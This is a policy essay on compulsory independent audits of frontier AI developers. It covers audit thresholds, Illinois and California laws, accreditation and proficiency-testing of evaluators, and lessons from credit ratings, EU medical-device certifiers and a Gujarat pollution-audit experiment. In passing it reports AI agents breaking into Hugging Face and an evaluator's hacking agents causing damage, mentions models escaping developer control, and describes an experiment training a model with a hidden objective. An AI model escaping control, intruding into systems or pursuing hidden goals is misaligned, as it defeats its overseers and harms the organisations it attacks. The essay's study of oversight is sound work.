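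The laboratory with no products spends more than three of the others but is never audited. This is a serious omission, because a model can escape its developer's control or be stolen before the developer has sold anything. A spending threshold with no minimum revenue would cover such laboratories.

Fast-growing developers can also remain outside the rules for a time. A company whose annual revenue first exceeded $500 million in 2028 would not qualify in Illinois until January 2029, and its audit duty would begin 90 days later. It could not avoid qualifying by splitting into subsidiaries, because both laws add together the revenue of companies under common control.

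The computing threshold will become less reliable as training becomes more efficient. If the computing needed for a given ability halved every year (an invented rate), a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take an eighth of that in three years. The FRONTIER Act directs the Under Secretary to consider such advances when reviewing the thresholds but allows only increases, although more efficient training would usually call for a decrease. The EU's AI Act presumes that models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American figure, pose systemic risk, but the Commission can move this threshold in either direction or designate a model below it.

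A developer above the threshold can still avoid the audit by leaving the jurisdiction. The careless developer would give up any market worth less than 24 to it rather than face a rigorous audit, while the careful one gains from the audit and stays. The audited developers would then again be the more careful ones, which is advantageous selection. A developer would lose less by leaving Illinois than by leaving the United States, which is one argument for a federal law. Even a federal law would have limited force against a foreign company that has no American assets and publishes models for anyone to download. The Illinois audits have not begun, so these are predictions based on incentives.

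### Whether developers would do only the minimum

One objection to compulsory audits is that a developer may give the auditor only what the law demands. It might also end voluntary work that revealed more. For example, Anthropic lets METR's staff talk informally with its employees, which Illinois does not require. Once Anthropic has to pay for a statutory audit, its managers could decide that METR's access is no longer worth the trouble. Auditors, too, would check that documents exist rather than judge whether a model is dangerous, because a document check is easier to defend.

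A voluntary test may be for show. The developer can choose a model that it expects to do well, narrow the questions, and then advertise the evaluator's name. A dull audit of every large developer may find more than an impressive one limited to what each developer wanted to reveal. The objection that compulsion could lead developers to withdraw voluntary access is strongest for the most open developers, which have the most to withdraw, and weakest for those that now offer none.

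A law can reduce the problem by making voluntary work visible. Both the Illinois law and the FRONTIER Act require large developers to publish how far third parties took part in assessing each new model. If a developer stopped inviting outside evaluators once the statutory audits began, its reports would show the change.

Compulsory examination also does not guarantee that anyone will fix the problems it finds. Under the FRONTIER Act, the largest developers would have to respond to an IVO's recommendations within 14 days, and the IVO would then state whether the response was adequate. The bill leaves the rules on when a developer must act on the recommendations to later regulations. It would let the government suspend a model only when there is an imminent catastrophic risk. Fathom (2026), which promotes licensed private evaluators and supports the bill, wants the government to be able to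 make companies close gaps before a risk reaches that point.

### Why large developers want compulsory audits

In September 2026 OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, endorsed parts of the FRONTIER Act, including its audit requirement. According to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*, this was the first time the company had backed a federal mandate for outside assessment. *Illinois Passes Landmark AI Safety Bill Requiring Audits of AI Companies* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had already supported SB 315.

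On the charitable reading, these companies want to be careful but would be at a disadvantage if they were careful alone. A developer that volunteers for a rigorous audit bears a cost of 12 that its rivals avoid. If the law makes every rival bear that cost too, the developer is no worse off relative to them, and it gains some protection from the consequences of a rival's disaster.

On a sceptical reading, laboratories give up little by supporting a mandate. Advocates of SB 315 say that it formalises practices many leading laboratories already claim to follow, so those laboratories would have to change little, and they would still choose their own auditors. OpenAI also had good reason to want to look responsible when it endorsed the federal mandate, two months after its agents broke into Hugging Face.

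The thresholds make it unlikely that large developers want to burden newcomers, as sceptics may also suspect. Smaller companies are exempt, and a company that has spent $1 billion on AI can afford an auditor.

Pre-emption is a more plausible motive. The bill that OpenAI endorsed would have replaced several state laws with a single federal one, and Broadband Breakfast asks whether the industry would accept audits in exchange. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Matt Schruers, who leads a technology trade group, denies that pre-emption is an end in itself and says companies want one consistent national standard. Pre-emption cannot be the only motive, because OpenAI and Anthropic also backed SB 315, which offered no pre-emption.

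Trahan's rewrite provides a better test of OpenAI's motives. If stronger state laws survive, a developer that mainly wants its rivals examined should still support the audits, but one that mainly wants to be rid of those laws should lose interest. OpenAI's support for a law under which somebody else chose its auditor would be even more persuasive.

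## Accrediting and licensing evaluators

Compulsory audits bring work to bad evaluators as well as good ones, and even careful developers may prefer a lax evaluator. Lawmakers can limit the damage by controlling who may offer audits. They can set up accreditation, in which a recognised body formally confirms that an evaluator is competent and independent. They can also make it illegal to audit without a licence, which the state can withdraw.

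California enacted two laws in September 2026 that separate permission to audit AI from a judgement of the auditor's competence. AB 1405 creates a public registry of AI auditors. From 2029 nobody may sell or conduct a "covered" audit in the state without registering, according to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). A covered audit checks the internal controls that a company needs to comply with state law. Registration involves no test of competence. Under SB 813, the state's Government Operations Agency will designate auditors with proven expertise as independent verification organisations (IVOs), but designation is optional, according to the text in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026).

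SB 813 expressly makes hiring an IVO and undergoing an audit voluntary, so the title of CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* is misleading. A developer may still benefit from an audit that follows a standard identified under the law, because the audit counts as relevant, though not conclusive, evidence if someone later sues the developer over harm from its model.

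California may soon license IVOs and make large developers submit to them, as recommended in *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, a report that the state released in November. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* says a panel of four experts drew up the recommendations, but according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the Government Operations Agency developed the report and consulted the experts. One of the four, Gillian Hadfield, had already argued publicly for licensed private evaluators, so her support was no surprise. The recommendations have no legal force unless the legislature acts on them, as UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* points out.

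Two designs from outside government are useful for comparison. Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation programme for frontier AI auditors and a separate body to oversee them. ISO/IEC 42006, an international standard published in July 2025, already sets requirements for bodies that certify how companies manage AI.

| Design | Check of competence at entry | Who decides | What ends approval |
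|---|---|---|---|
| AB 1405 registry | None; the auditor files a description of its methods | Government Operations Agency | A violation, after notice and a chance to correct or contest it |
| SB 813 designation | Documents, judged against criteria the agency has yet to publish | Government Operations Agency | Conflicts of interest, false statements, poor security and other grounds |
| California's proposed licence | Technical expertise | The state | Loss of independence or expertise |
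| Brundage and colleagues' proposal | Tiered certification, with specialties | An accreditation programme, with an overseer above the auditors | Loss of accreditation |
| ISO/IEC 42006 | Documents, office visits and observed audits | A national accreditation body | Suspension or withdrawal |

### What to require

SB 813 directs the agency to consider whether an applicant has "sufficient technical expertise", which is a vague standard. An evaluator skilled at testing whether a model helps with biological weapons may know little about preventing theft of the model. Brundage and colleagues therefore want certifications to have specialty endorsements as well as tiers.

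Brundage and colleagues' four AI Assurance Levels could supply the tiers. At level 1, which reflects the best current practice, the auditor can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At level 2, the auditor sees more private information, takes less on trust and examines risks across the whole company. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as the baseline for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They do not think levels 3 and 4 are feasible yet. An accreditor could approve an evaluator only for level 1 audits of cybersecurity, for example. Without such limits, an evaluator could earn approval on easy work and then use it to sell harder work.

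ISO/IEC 42006 has a different limit, which is that it suits audits of governance much better than tests of what a model can do. It applies to bodies that certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI published in December 2023. An auditor who is competent under ISO/IEC 42006 can tell whether a company has procedures for identifying and handling risks and whether it follows them, but the company could do all this and still release a dangerous model.

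A competent evaluator is of little use if it has a reason to hide what it finds. SB 813 lets an IVO take payment from the developer it assesses, at reasonable market rates, as long as neither the payment nor its amount depends on the results. The IVO must also be independent of the developer in its operations and management. Under AB 1405, which is more detailed, a registered auditor cannot evaluate its own work or assign anyone who held a responsible position in the audited activity at that company during the previous 12 months.

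Legislators weakened one of these rules. An earlier version of AB 1405 would have stopped an auditor from taking a job with the audited company for 12 months after the audit. The enacted law forbids individuals to seek, negotiate or accept such a job only while they are taking part in the audit. The evaluator in Bak-Coleman's example could not discuss a lucrative offer during his evaluation, but he could accept one the day after he finished. If he expected an offer, he would still have a reason to slant his findings in the company's favor.

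All these rules cover ties that can be listed on a form, but Rif Saurous of METR told California senators that auditors are also under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI companies so that the companies will keep working with them. An accreditor cannot remove that pressure by checking an evaluator's finances. The November report suggests that the state consider assigning evaluations itself, which would address the pressure more directly.

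Evaluators need good security because access to an unreleased model makes them a target for thieves. An evaluator that tests hacking agents can also do damage by mistake, as ITPro says Irregular did. Under SB 813, lapses in cybersecurity are a reason to consider suspending an IVO, but security is not among the minimum criteria for designating one. The agency can add it and should, because by the time a lapse leads to suspension, the model may already have been stolen.

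An accreditor could hire penetration testers to attack an evaluator's systems before approving it. A high security standard would be expensive for small evaluators. They can avoid much of the expense by working on the developer's premises with the developer's equipment, as METR does at Anthropic, but they then depend on the developer for their tools.

### How to test an evaluator

An IVO applicant in California will have to submit its qualifications, its proposed methods and any documents the agency needs to verify them. Accreditation bodies in the ISO system go further and send assessors to watch certifiers carry out real audits. But the assessors do not know which faults are there to find, so they can see that an auditor asked sensible questions but cannot tell whether the auditor missed something.

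A proficiency test solves this by using cases whose correct answers the tester already knows. Suppose an accreditor plants 20 faults in a set of models and training records, and an evaluator passes if it finds at least 16. If the evaluator finds each fault with probability p, independently of the others, its chance of finding exactly k of them is

C(20, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)²⁰⁻ᵏ

where C(20, k) is the number of ways to choose k faults from 20. Adding the results for 16, 17, 18, 19 and 20 gives its chance of passing. An evaluator that finds 90% of faults passes about 96% of the time, and one that finds 60% passes about 5% of the time.

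| Share of faults the evaluator finds | Passes if the mark is 14 | Passes if the mark is 16 | Passes if the mark is 18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | Over 99% | 96% | 68% |
| 75% | 79% | 41% | 9% |
| 60% | 25% | 5% | 0.4% |

A pass mark of 14 would let in a quarter of the weak evaluators, while 18 would turn away about a third of the good ones. The right mark depends on which mistake is worse. If hardly any evaluators are available, an accreditor may reasonably prefer 14 and supervise those that only just pass.

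The number of faults also matters. With five faults and a pass mark of four, the good evaluator would pass 92% of the time and the weak one 34%. The faults must also differ. If all 20 were versions of a single trick, an evaluator with a 60% chance of spotting the trick would find either all of them or none, and so would pass about 60% of the time.

Retakes make the test much less selective. Given three attempts with new faults each time, the evaluator that finds 60% of faults would have a 14% chance of passing at least once, and the one that finds 75% would have an 80% chance. An accreditor should therefore limit attempts or publish how many each evaluator needed.

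An evaluator could also pass by calling every case faulty. To prevent this, the accreditor could add 20 sound cases and fail any evaluator that wrongly flags more than four of them. An evaluator that flags 10% of sound cases would meet this condition 96% of the time, and one that flags 40% would meet it 5% of the time. If the two parts of the test are independent, an evaluator that is right 90% of the time on both faulty and sound cases would pass the whole test about 92% of the time.

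### Planted faults and real ones

People who plant faults can only plant the kinds they have thought of. They also tend to choose faults that are clear enough to mark as found or missed, but a real fault may appear in only one conversation in a million or result from several decisions that look harmless. An evaluator could therefore find 90% of the planted faults but a much smaller share of the real ones.

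An experiment at Anthropic shows that such tests are promising but hard to interpret. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to investigate the model without telling them its objective. Three teams found the objective. The fourth could only send the model questions and read its answers, while the others could also examine its internal workings and training data. The fourth team may therefore have failed more because of its limited access than for lack of skill. An accreditor should give every candidate the same access, matched to what developers allow in practice. Otherwise, an evaluator might pass with tools that it will never have on the job.

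Records of faults that developers found in their own models would be more realistic than planted ones, but developers would have to supply them, and candidates may have read about the famous ones. A mixture of real and planted faults would help, especially if the accreditor reported scores for each kind separately.

Candidates must not know the faults in advance, because they could then pass the test without being able to find faults themselves. A similar leak happened in American accounting, where the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects a sample of accounting firms' past audits. Staff at the firm KPMG obtained confidential lists of the audits the board planned to inspect, with help from people KPMG had hired from the board, and reviewed the files on those audits before the inspectors arrived. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which oversees the board, fined KPMG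 $50 million in 2019. AI accreditors face the same danger because they will recruit from a small group of people who may later work for evaluators.

An evaluator will behave differently if it knows it is being tested, even if it knows nothing about the faults. It may assign its best people and search for twice as long as usual. The accreditor could avoid this by hiding faults in an ordinary audit, but it would need the developer's help, and a developer that knew where they were could tell a favoured evaluator. Only a few of the developer's staff should know about the faults, and the accreditor should choose a different developer each time.

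A proficiency test measures whether an evaluator can find faults, but not whether it will report them to a paying client, since the evaluator has every reason to be candid with an accreditor that is marking its work. Secretly planting faults in an ordinary audit tests both, because the evaluator has to decide whether to put them in its report. A back-check, in which another evaluator examines a sample of the same cases, can test both with real faults.

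### Who decides

The Government Operations Agency will run both California schemes. It is independent of developers in that they do not own or pay it, but they will help write its criteria. SB 813 requires the agency to convene working groups that include engineers from competing AI companies as well as AI safety experts. Including competitors is a sensible precaution, since each has a reason to object to rules written to suit another. But they share an interest in lenient evaluators, and the law does not specify how many seats they get.

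Staffing will be hard. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) reports the agency's estimate that an earlier version of the auditor scheme would cost $5 million to $10 million a year. The upper figure matches the federal testing centre's whole budget, but the scheme would not have tested whether auditors could find problems.

The FRONTIER Act's licensing system would sit in the same department as that centre and might have the same problems. The Associated Press reports that Congress began asking in August why the centre had stopped publishing its results, and that by then OpenAI had urged policymakers to give the centre more money and support. An accreditor that needs the industry to lobby for its budget would find it hard to reject evaluators the industry likes.

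Brundage and colleagues suggest a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" modelled on the PCAOB. The government would give final approval to its standards, but the body could act as quickly as a private organisation and hold auditors to account by revoking their accreditation. They also want companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers to pay for published analyses of the quality of audits and auditors. These analyses would give outsiders evidence that did not come from the accreditor, though some of the money would come from companies that the auditors examine.

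The proposal has its own selection problem, because staff of METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and other organisations that might seek accreditation helped write it. It also calls for "the AI evaluation ecosystem" to establish the programme. Existing evaluators know most about the work, so a scheme designed without them would probably be poor. But they could unintentionally define competence as whatever they already do. An accreditor can guard against this by judging candidates mainly on the faults they find and letting them choose their own methods.

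### How long approval lasts and what ends it

An early draft of SB 813 would have had the attorney general designate private certifiers for renewable three-year terms. The enacted law sets no fixed term but requires each IVO to report annually on its standards and methods, any changes in its funding or governance that affect its independence, and any changes to the information in its application. An IVO does not have to report how many faults it found or how many it was later found to have missed.

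A fixed term matters because evaluators change. Suppose an evaluator finds 90% of faults when the state designates it, and then two of its best researchers leave and models become harder to examine. If it now finds 75%, its chance of passing the 16-fault test has fallen from 96% to 41%. Nobody would learn of the decline from an annual summary of its methods, and the evaluator itself might not know about it.

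Brundage and colleagues argue that an audit's findings should carry explicit conditions and lapse automatically when they no longer hold. An accreditor could treat its approvals the same way. Approval for level 2 audits might lapse if fewer than three of the named experts remained, or once developers adopted a kind of model that the last proficiency test did not cover. AB 1405 gives auditors 90 days to update published information after an important change, which is quicker than an annual report, but the update only records the change.

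SB 813 requires the agency to write procedures for suspension or termination that take into account failures to follow proper standards, false statements, conflicts of interest, poor record-keeping, weak security, and any conduct that reasonably casts doubt on an IVO's integrity or competence. The last item alone would cover most bad work, but bad work is hard to detect. AB 1405 helps a little by letting the public report misconduct and by forbidding auditors to silence or punish employees who do so. Protecting employees matters because an evaluator's own staff are often the only people who know that a report left something out.

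The record of TRUSTe and Responsible Care suggests that private bodies rarely expel anyone, and a state may also hesitate to revoke a licence. If there are only three licensed evaluators and one loses its licence, the other two may be unable to take on its clients. After Arthur Andersen collapsed in 2002, only four firms were left that could audit the largest American companies, and regulators have worried about losing another ever since. An accreditor with few evaluators therefore needs penalties less severe than revoking a licence, such as limiting an evaluator to simpler audits, barring it from new clients or making it repeat the proficiency test.

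### How accreditation selects evaluators

Evaluators decide whether to apply for accreditation much as developers decide whether to accept an audit. Suppose that applying costs $300,000 in staff time and fees, and that accredited evaluators earn $50,000 more per audit. A large consultancy that does 20 audits a year would earn an extra $1 million, so it applies. A specialist laboratory that does four would earn only an extra $200,000 and does not apply, even if it is certain of approval and finds more faults than the consultancy does.

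If approval lasted three years, the specialist would gain $600,000 at a cost of $300,000, so it would apply. Longer terms help small evaluators but leave weak evaluators unexamined for longer. An accreditor could keep the frequent tests and reduce the paperwork, or charge small evaluators less.

Registration fees could have a similar effect in California. AB 1405 caps them at the reasonable cost of running the scheme. If fees had to cover even $5 million a year and 20 auditors registered, each would owe $250,000 a year. The state can set fees lower and pay the rest itself.

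The law also gives accountants an easier route. Licensed accountants and accounting firms that follow their own profession's standards automatically satisfy AB 1405's requirements on independence and the contents of reports. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* notes that the state's Board of Accountancy will coordinate enforcement against them. The accounting standards are serious and took decades to develop. They suit a check of whether a company followed its own procedures, but they were not written for testing whether a model sabotages its overseers. The exemption will tend to bring in large accounting firms, which may be well suited to covered audits but poorly suited to more technical work.

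Strict independence rules can shut out the few people who know how to do the work. Suppose 40 people in the world can properly examine a large training run. Twenty-five have worked for a frontier developer, ten of them in the past year, and four of those ten at the developer under examination. A ban on anyone who has ever worked for a developer would leave 15 people. A ban on those who left any developer in the past year would leave 30, and a ban on those who left the developer under examination in the past year would leave 36. AB 1405's rule is closest to the last. That seems the better balance for frontier AI, provided the rule also excludes people who own shares in a developer, since a former employee's shares can matter more than the date he left.

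The ban on evaluators reviewing their own work could exclude whole organisations. If Apollo helped to design the anti-scheming training methods it worked on with OpenAI, it could not conduct a covered audit of them. The ban is reasonable because evaluators are poorly placed to find flaws in their own ideas, but it also lets a developer disqualify a demanding evaluator by first hiring it as an adviser.

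SB 813's ban on operational dependence may be harder to meet. Stan (2026) reports in *California is deciding who may verify AI* that METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack used $400,000 worth of tokens, which OpenAI paid for with credits. The agency could decide that such an evaluator depends on the developer. METR has commitments of about $71 million and could probably pay for its own tokens, but a newer evaluator with a budget of $1 million could not, so the ban might leave only the best-funded evaluators. Requiring developers to provide a fixed allowance of tokens to every approved evaluator would avoid this, because the allowance would not depend on a developer's goodwill.

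The mix of applicants also affects how reliable approval is. Suppose 100 evaluators take the 20-fault test, of whom half are good and find 90% of faults, and half are weak and find 60%. About 48 good evaluators and three weak ones will pass, so roughly 95% of approved evaluators are good. If only ten of the 100 applicants are good, about ten good evaluators and five weak ones will pass the same test, so a third of approved evaluators are weak. An accreditor that drives away good evaluators with paperwork therefore loses their work and makes its approval less reliable.

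### Europe's notified bodies

The European Union has used private evaluators for medical devices since the 1990s. Before selling a higher-risk device, a manufacturer needs a certificate from a notified body, a private organisation that a national government has approved. Under the original rules, the manufacturer could choose and pay any suitable notified body in any member country, and the certificate was valid throughout the union.

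In 2010 French inspectors discovered that Poly Implant Prothèse, a French manufacturer, had been filling breast implants with cheap industrial silicone not approved for medical use. Several hundred thousand women worldwide had received the company's implants. A court convicted the company's founder of fraud in 2013. He had admitted to police that he told employees to hide the truth from the notified body, the German company TÜV Rheinland.

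TÜV was a large and experienced organisation, so a rule that admitted only reputable evaluators would have let it in. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union in *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland* (2017), TÜV visited the manufacturer eight times between 1998 and 2008, always with notice, and never inspected the company's business records or ordered an inspection of the implants. The court held that EU law placed no general duty on notified bodies to make surprise visits, inspect records or examine devices, although they had to act if they saw evidence that a device might not meet the requirements. Notified bodies were allowed to make surprise visits, but one that insisted on them risked losing clients to one that did not.

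In 2012 journalists from the BMJ, a medical journal, and The Daily Telegraph in effect ran a secret proficiency test of notified bodies. They invented a hip implant with the same dangerous design flaws as one already withdrawn from sale, and approached notified bodies as its manufacturer. One was prepared to approve it. Because the journalists were looking for a lenient body, their result doesn't show how common such bodies were, but a manufacturer with a bad device would have looked for one too.

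A single lenient evaluator can be enough to let a dangerous product through. Europe had about 80 notified bodies for medical devices at the time. If each independently rejected a dangerous device 95% of the time, the chance that all 80 would reject it was under 2%. Each national government approved and supervised its own notified bodies, and some did so less strictly than others. A manufacturer that chose its notified body therefore also chose which government supervised that body, so the same selection problem arose with supervisors.

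The EU began to change this in 2013. Experts from the European Commission and other member countries now join a national authority when it assesses a notified body, so a lenient government can no longer approve one unobserved. The Medical Device Regulation of 2017 made all existing notified bodies reapply under stricter rules on staff and independence. It also requires a surprise audit of each manufacturer at least once every five years, including tests of sample devices. A manufacturer can no longer apply to two notified bodies at once for the same assessment, and if it withdraws an application before a decision, the notified body must tell the others.

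These changes address the known failures, but approval under the new rules was slow. When the regulation took effect in May 2021, only about 20 notified bodies had obtained approval. Manufacturers faced long waits, and in 2023 legislators gave many older devices until the end of 2027 or 2028 to comply. Some of the missing notified bodies may have been too weak to pass, and others good but small and unwilling to bear the cost, but we cannot tell from the fall in numbers alone. An AI accreditor could reduce the risk of such a shortage by approving evaluators for simple audits first, then for harder ones as they pass further tests.

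California could face a milder version of the original European problem. SB 813 directs the agency, where practicable, to accept audits prepared for substantially similar requirements elsewhere. Mondaq says this equivalence is not automatic, so the agency can refuse an audit from a weaker scheme. To do that, it would have to examine how the other scheme approves its evaluators. Otherwise, the most lenient scheme whose audits California accepts would set the standard.

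Europe's reforms did not change who does the hiring. Manufacturers still choose their notified body and pay its fees.

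## Deciding who picks and pays the evaluator

Licensing can exclude the worst evaluators, but a developer that hires its own evaluator, as European device manufacturers do, can still pick its favourite from the rest. Even if every licensed evaluator is honest and equally skilled, the developer can hire several and publish only the most favourable result.

### How shopping turns a failure into a pass

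Suppose a model's true risk is one unit over the limit. An honest evaluator measures the risk with a normally distributed error whose standard deviation is one unit, so about two thirds of measurements fall within one unit of the truth. The model passes only if the error is at least one unit in the developer's favour, which happens 16% of the time. If the developer hires five evaluators whose errors are independent, the chance that all five fail the model is 0.84⁵, or 42%, so the chance of at least one pass is 58%.

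| Number of evaluations | Chance that at least one passes the model | Chance that their average passes it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 16% |
| 2 | 29% | 8% |
| 3 | 40% | 4% |
| 5 | 58% | 1% |
| 10 | 82% | Under 0.1% |

More evaluations help the developer if it publishes only the best one, and hurt it if the public sees them all.

Shopping also makes every pass less informative. A single evaluation would pass a safer model, one unit under the limit, 84% of the time, about five times as often as it would pass the dangerous one. With five attempts, the safer model almost always gets a pass and the dangerous one gets one 58% of the time, so the safer model is less than twice as likely to pass.

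A public register would remove the developer's advantage. Before each evaluation, the developer and evaluator would record who was doing it, the model version and the method. Afterwards they would add the result or state that the developer had withheld it. Readers could then see that a single pass came from five attempts. If the other four were failures, that record would be about 150 times as likely to come from the dangerous model as from the safe one. Leading medical journals adopted a similar rule in 2005, requiring researchers to register clinical trials before enrolling patients.

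The register would have to distinguish shopping for a lenient evaluator from retesting after a repair. A developer that fails, fixes the fault and returns for another test is behaving well, so each entry should record what has changed since the last failure. A register also cannot catch a developer that already knows which evaluator is lenient, because that developer needs to hire only one. Preventing this requires someone other than the developer to choose the evaluator.

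### Credit ratings before 2008

Credit rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay its debts. They once sold these ratings to investors, but since the 1970s the companies and banks that issue the debt have paid for them. Skreta and Veldkamp quote Tom McGuire, a former chief of the agency Moody's, as saying that under this arrangement a bank paid only if it got the rating it wanted. Otherwise, it could adjust the numbers or try a competitor such as Standard & Poor's (S&P).

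This arrangement was decades old by the financial crisis of 2008, so it cannot by itself explain why inflated ratings became a problem only shortly before then. *Ratings shopping and asset complexity* (Skreta and Veldkamp, 2009) offers growing asset complexity as an explanation. In its model, issuers see several ratings and disclose only the most favourable. Agencies give similar ratings to a simple asset, so issuers gain little from shopping around. Once assets become complex enough, the ratings differ and issuers gain from shopping around. The model assumes that every agency honestly reports an unbiased forecast, but the published ratings are still too high because issuers select them.

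The example of the dangerous model shows the same pattern. If an evaluation's standard deviation were half a unit, the model would pass a single evaluation 2% of the time and at least one of five 11% of the time. With a standard deviation of two units, the figures would be 31% and 84%. Frontier models are closer to the complex assets, since evaluators still lack reliable methods for many of the worst risks.

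Skreta and Veldkamp's argument is theoretical, and agencies may also have adjusted their ratings to please whoever paid. John Jiang, Mary Harris Stanford and Yuan Xie tested this in *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (2012). Moody's began charging issuers a few years before S&P did, so they could compare the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds before and after S&P switched. While S&P still charged investors, its ratings were lower than Moody's. After it switched in 1974, its ratings rose to match. They rose mainly for bonds that promised higher fees or had lower credit quality, where S&P had the most to gain from rating generously.

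*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites two further studies, both on credit ratings. Strobl and Xia compared ratings of the same companies by an agency that issuers paid and one that investors paid. The ratings differed more where the issuer-paid agency probably had more business at stake. Griffin and Tang studied one agency's ratings of collateralised debt obligations, which are bundles of loans or bonds. The agency's internal surveillance team judged these more accurately than the team that dealt with clients, and the difference between the two teams' judgements predicted later downgrades. This suggests that some staff had a more accurate view of the risks than the ratings the agency sold reflected.

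In 2008 New York's attorney general reached an agreement with the credit rating agencies that required issuers to pay them upfront. An agency no longer had to deliver a particular rating to collect its fee. But an issuer could still choose a more generous agency next time, and the growth of Fitch had given it a third large agency to choose from. Duflo and colleagues wrote in 2013 that they knew of no enacted reform that had fundamentally changed third-party auditors' incentives, so they tested one themselves.

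### The Gujarat experiment

In 1996 the High Court of the Indian state of Gujarat set up a scheme that required heavily polluting factories to submit a yearly audit of their emissions. Each factory hired and paid its own auditor, who was supposed to visit three times a year to take readings. Audit teams had to be recertified every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor who filed false reports could lose certification. But plants reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees (just under $500) for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost roughly 40,000 to carry out. At that price, some auditors were probably not taking all the readings they reported.

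Duflo and colleagues worked with the state's pollution regulator to test a different system at 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly assigned 233 of the plants to the new system for 2009 and 2010 and left the rest under the old one. The new system had four parts:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
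3. Staff from independent engineering colleges back-checked a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks and always without warning.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Late in the second year, the colleges also made surprise visits to plants under the old system. Auditors had reported that 93% of these plants met the limit for particulates, the fine matter in smoke, but the colleges found that 59% exceeded it. Many auditors had reported readings between 75% and 100% of the limit, presumably because a reading just under the limit attracted less attention than a very low one.

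| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings falsely reported as within the limit, all pollutants | 29% | About 5% |
| Auditors' particulate readings just below the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Colleges' particulate readings just below the limit | 19% | 14% |
| Average under-reporting, in standard deviations | 0.30 | 0.09 |

The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, though it did not end them.

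It achieved this by improving the work of existing auditors, not by attracting better ones. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once. When Duflo and colleagues compared each firm only with itself, firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit at plants assigned to them than at plants that had hired them. This may be the experiment's most useful result for designers of AI oversight, because it suggests that changing who picks and pays evaluators can improve the work of existing ones.

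About six months after the last audits, plants under the new system also polluted less than the others, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Part of this gap came from a few very dirty plants under the old system, and the gap shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 when the researchers capped the highest readings. The improvement was mostly in water pollution and at the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within legal limits barely changed.

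The regulator's penalties probably explain this pattern. When its own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, the regulator threatened to close the plant or cut off its utilities over 70% of the time. For plants less than 50% over the limit, it did so under 10% of the time, so those plants had little to fear from an honest report.

Because the researchers introduced the parts as a package, they could not measure the effect of each. Reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, when auditors began to be paid for accuracy. This suggests that the accuracy pay helped, but other things may have changed at the same time. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on one another. Without back-checks, an auditor could keep the higher fee and still invent readings. If plants still chose their auditors, those known to be lenient would still get work. An auditor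 paid too little to cover the cost of taking readings would skip them, no matter who had chosen him.

They tentatively estimate benefits of $7,300 per plant against costs of $1,300, although these figures depend on strong assumptions. They also warn that the effects might fade after two years, for example if the back-checkers began to collude with the auditors.

### What carries over to a small field

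Gujarat had dozens of audit firms, hundreds of plants, and pollutants that any competent technician could measure, whereas frontier AI has about ten developers and few evaluators able to examine them.

Assignment also suits frontier AI, because evaluators can't win work by being lenient once somebody other than the developer chooses them. A lottery should include only evaluators with the right skills, which might leave two or three. Suppose three evaluators would find 90%, 75% and 60% of a model's faults. An evaluator chosen by lottery would find 75% on average, while a developer that wanted an easy pass would choose the one that finds 60%. If that developer could reject one evaluator without giving a reason, it would reject the best, and the lottery average would fall to 67.5%. Developers have legitimate objections to some evaluators, but they should have to prove a conflict of interest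 or a security problem to whoever makes the assignment.

Assignments should also last longer than they did in Gujarat, where an auditor needed about a day for each visit. Duflo and colleagues suggest terms of more than a year when an auditor must spend heavily on learning a client's business. An evaluator may need months to understand how a developer trains and monitors its models, so two or three years seems reasonable, provided the developer has no say over renewal.

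Central payment is less useful on its own, because many evaluators, such as METR, need access more than money. A central fund for AI would therefore have to come with a requirement that developers give a fixed package of access, computing power and staff time to whichever evaluator is chosen.

Back-checkers have to re-examine part of each audit rather than a sample of whole audits. If they re-examined a random 20% of audits, an evaluator that did two a year would escape checking in 64% of years. If each audit contained 50 findings and the evaluator had softened five of them, a back-checker who re-examined ten findings at random would miss all five only 31% of the time. Recognising a softened finding takes skill, however, and honest evaluators may disagree about a model where honest technicians testing water would not.

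The back-checkers should not compete for work with the evaluators they check. In Gujarat, the engineering colleges that did the back-checks could not audit the same plants. A rival AI evaluator might exaggerate mistakes to win a client, or overlook them in the hope that its own would be overlooked in turn. A public body such as the UK AI Security Institute would be better placed to do the checks, if it had the staff and the developer had to give it access.

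Accuracy pay suits questions with a checkable answer, such as how often a model complies with dangerous requests, but not a judgement that the risk of catastrophe is low. Nobody knows the right answer to that, so the evaluator would earn its bonus by guessing what the back-checker thinks. If there were only four evaluators, a bonus for meeting a fixed standard would also work better than dividing them into quarters, as in Gujarat.

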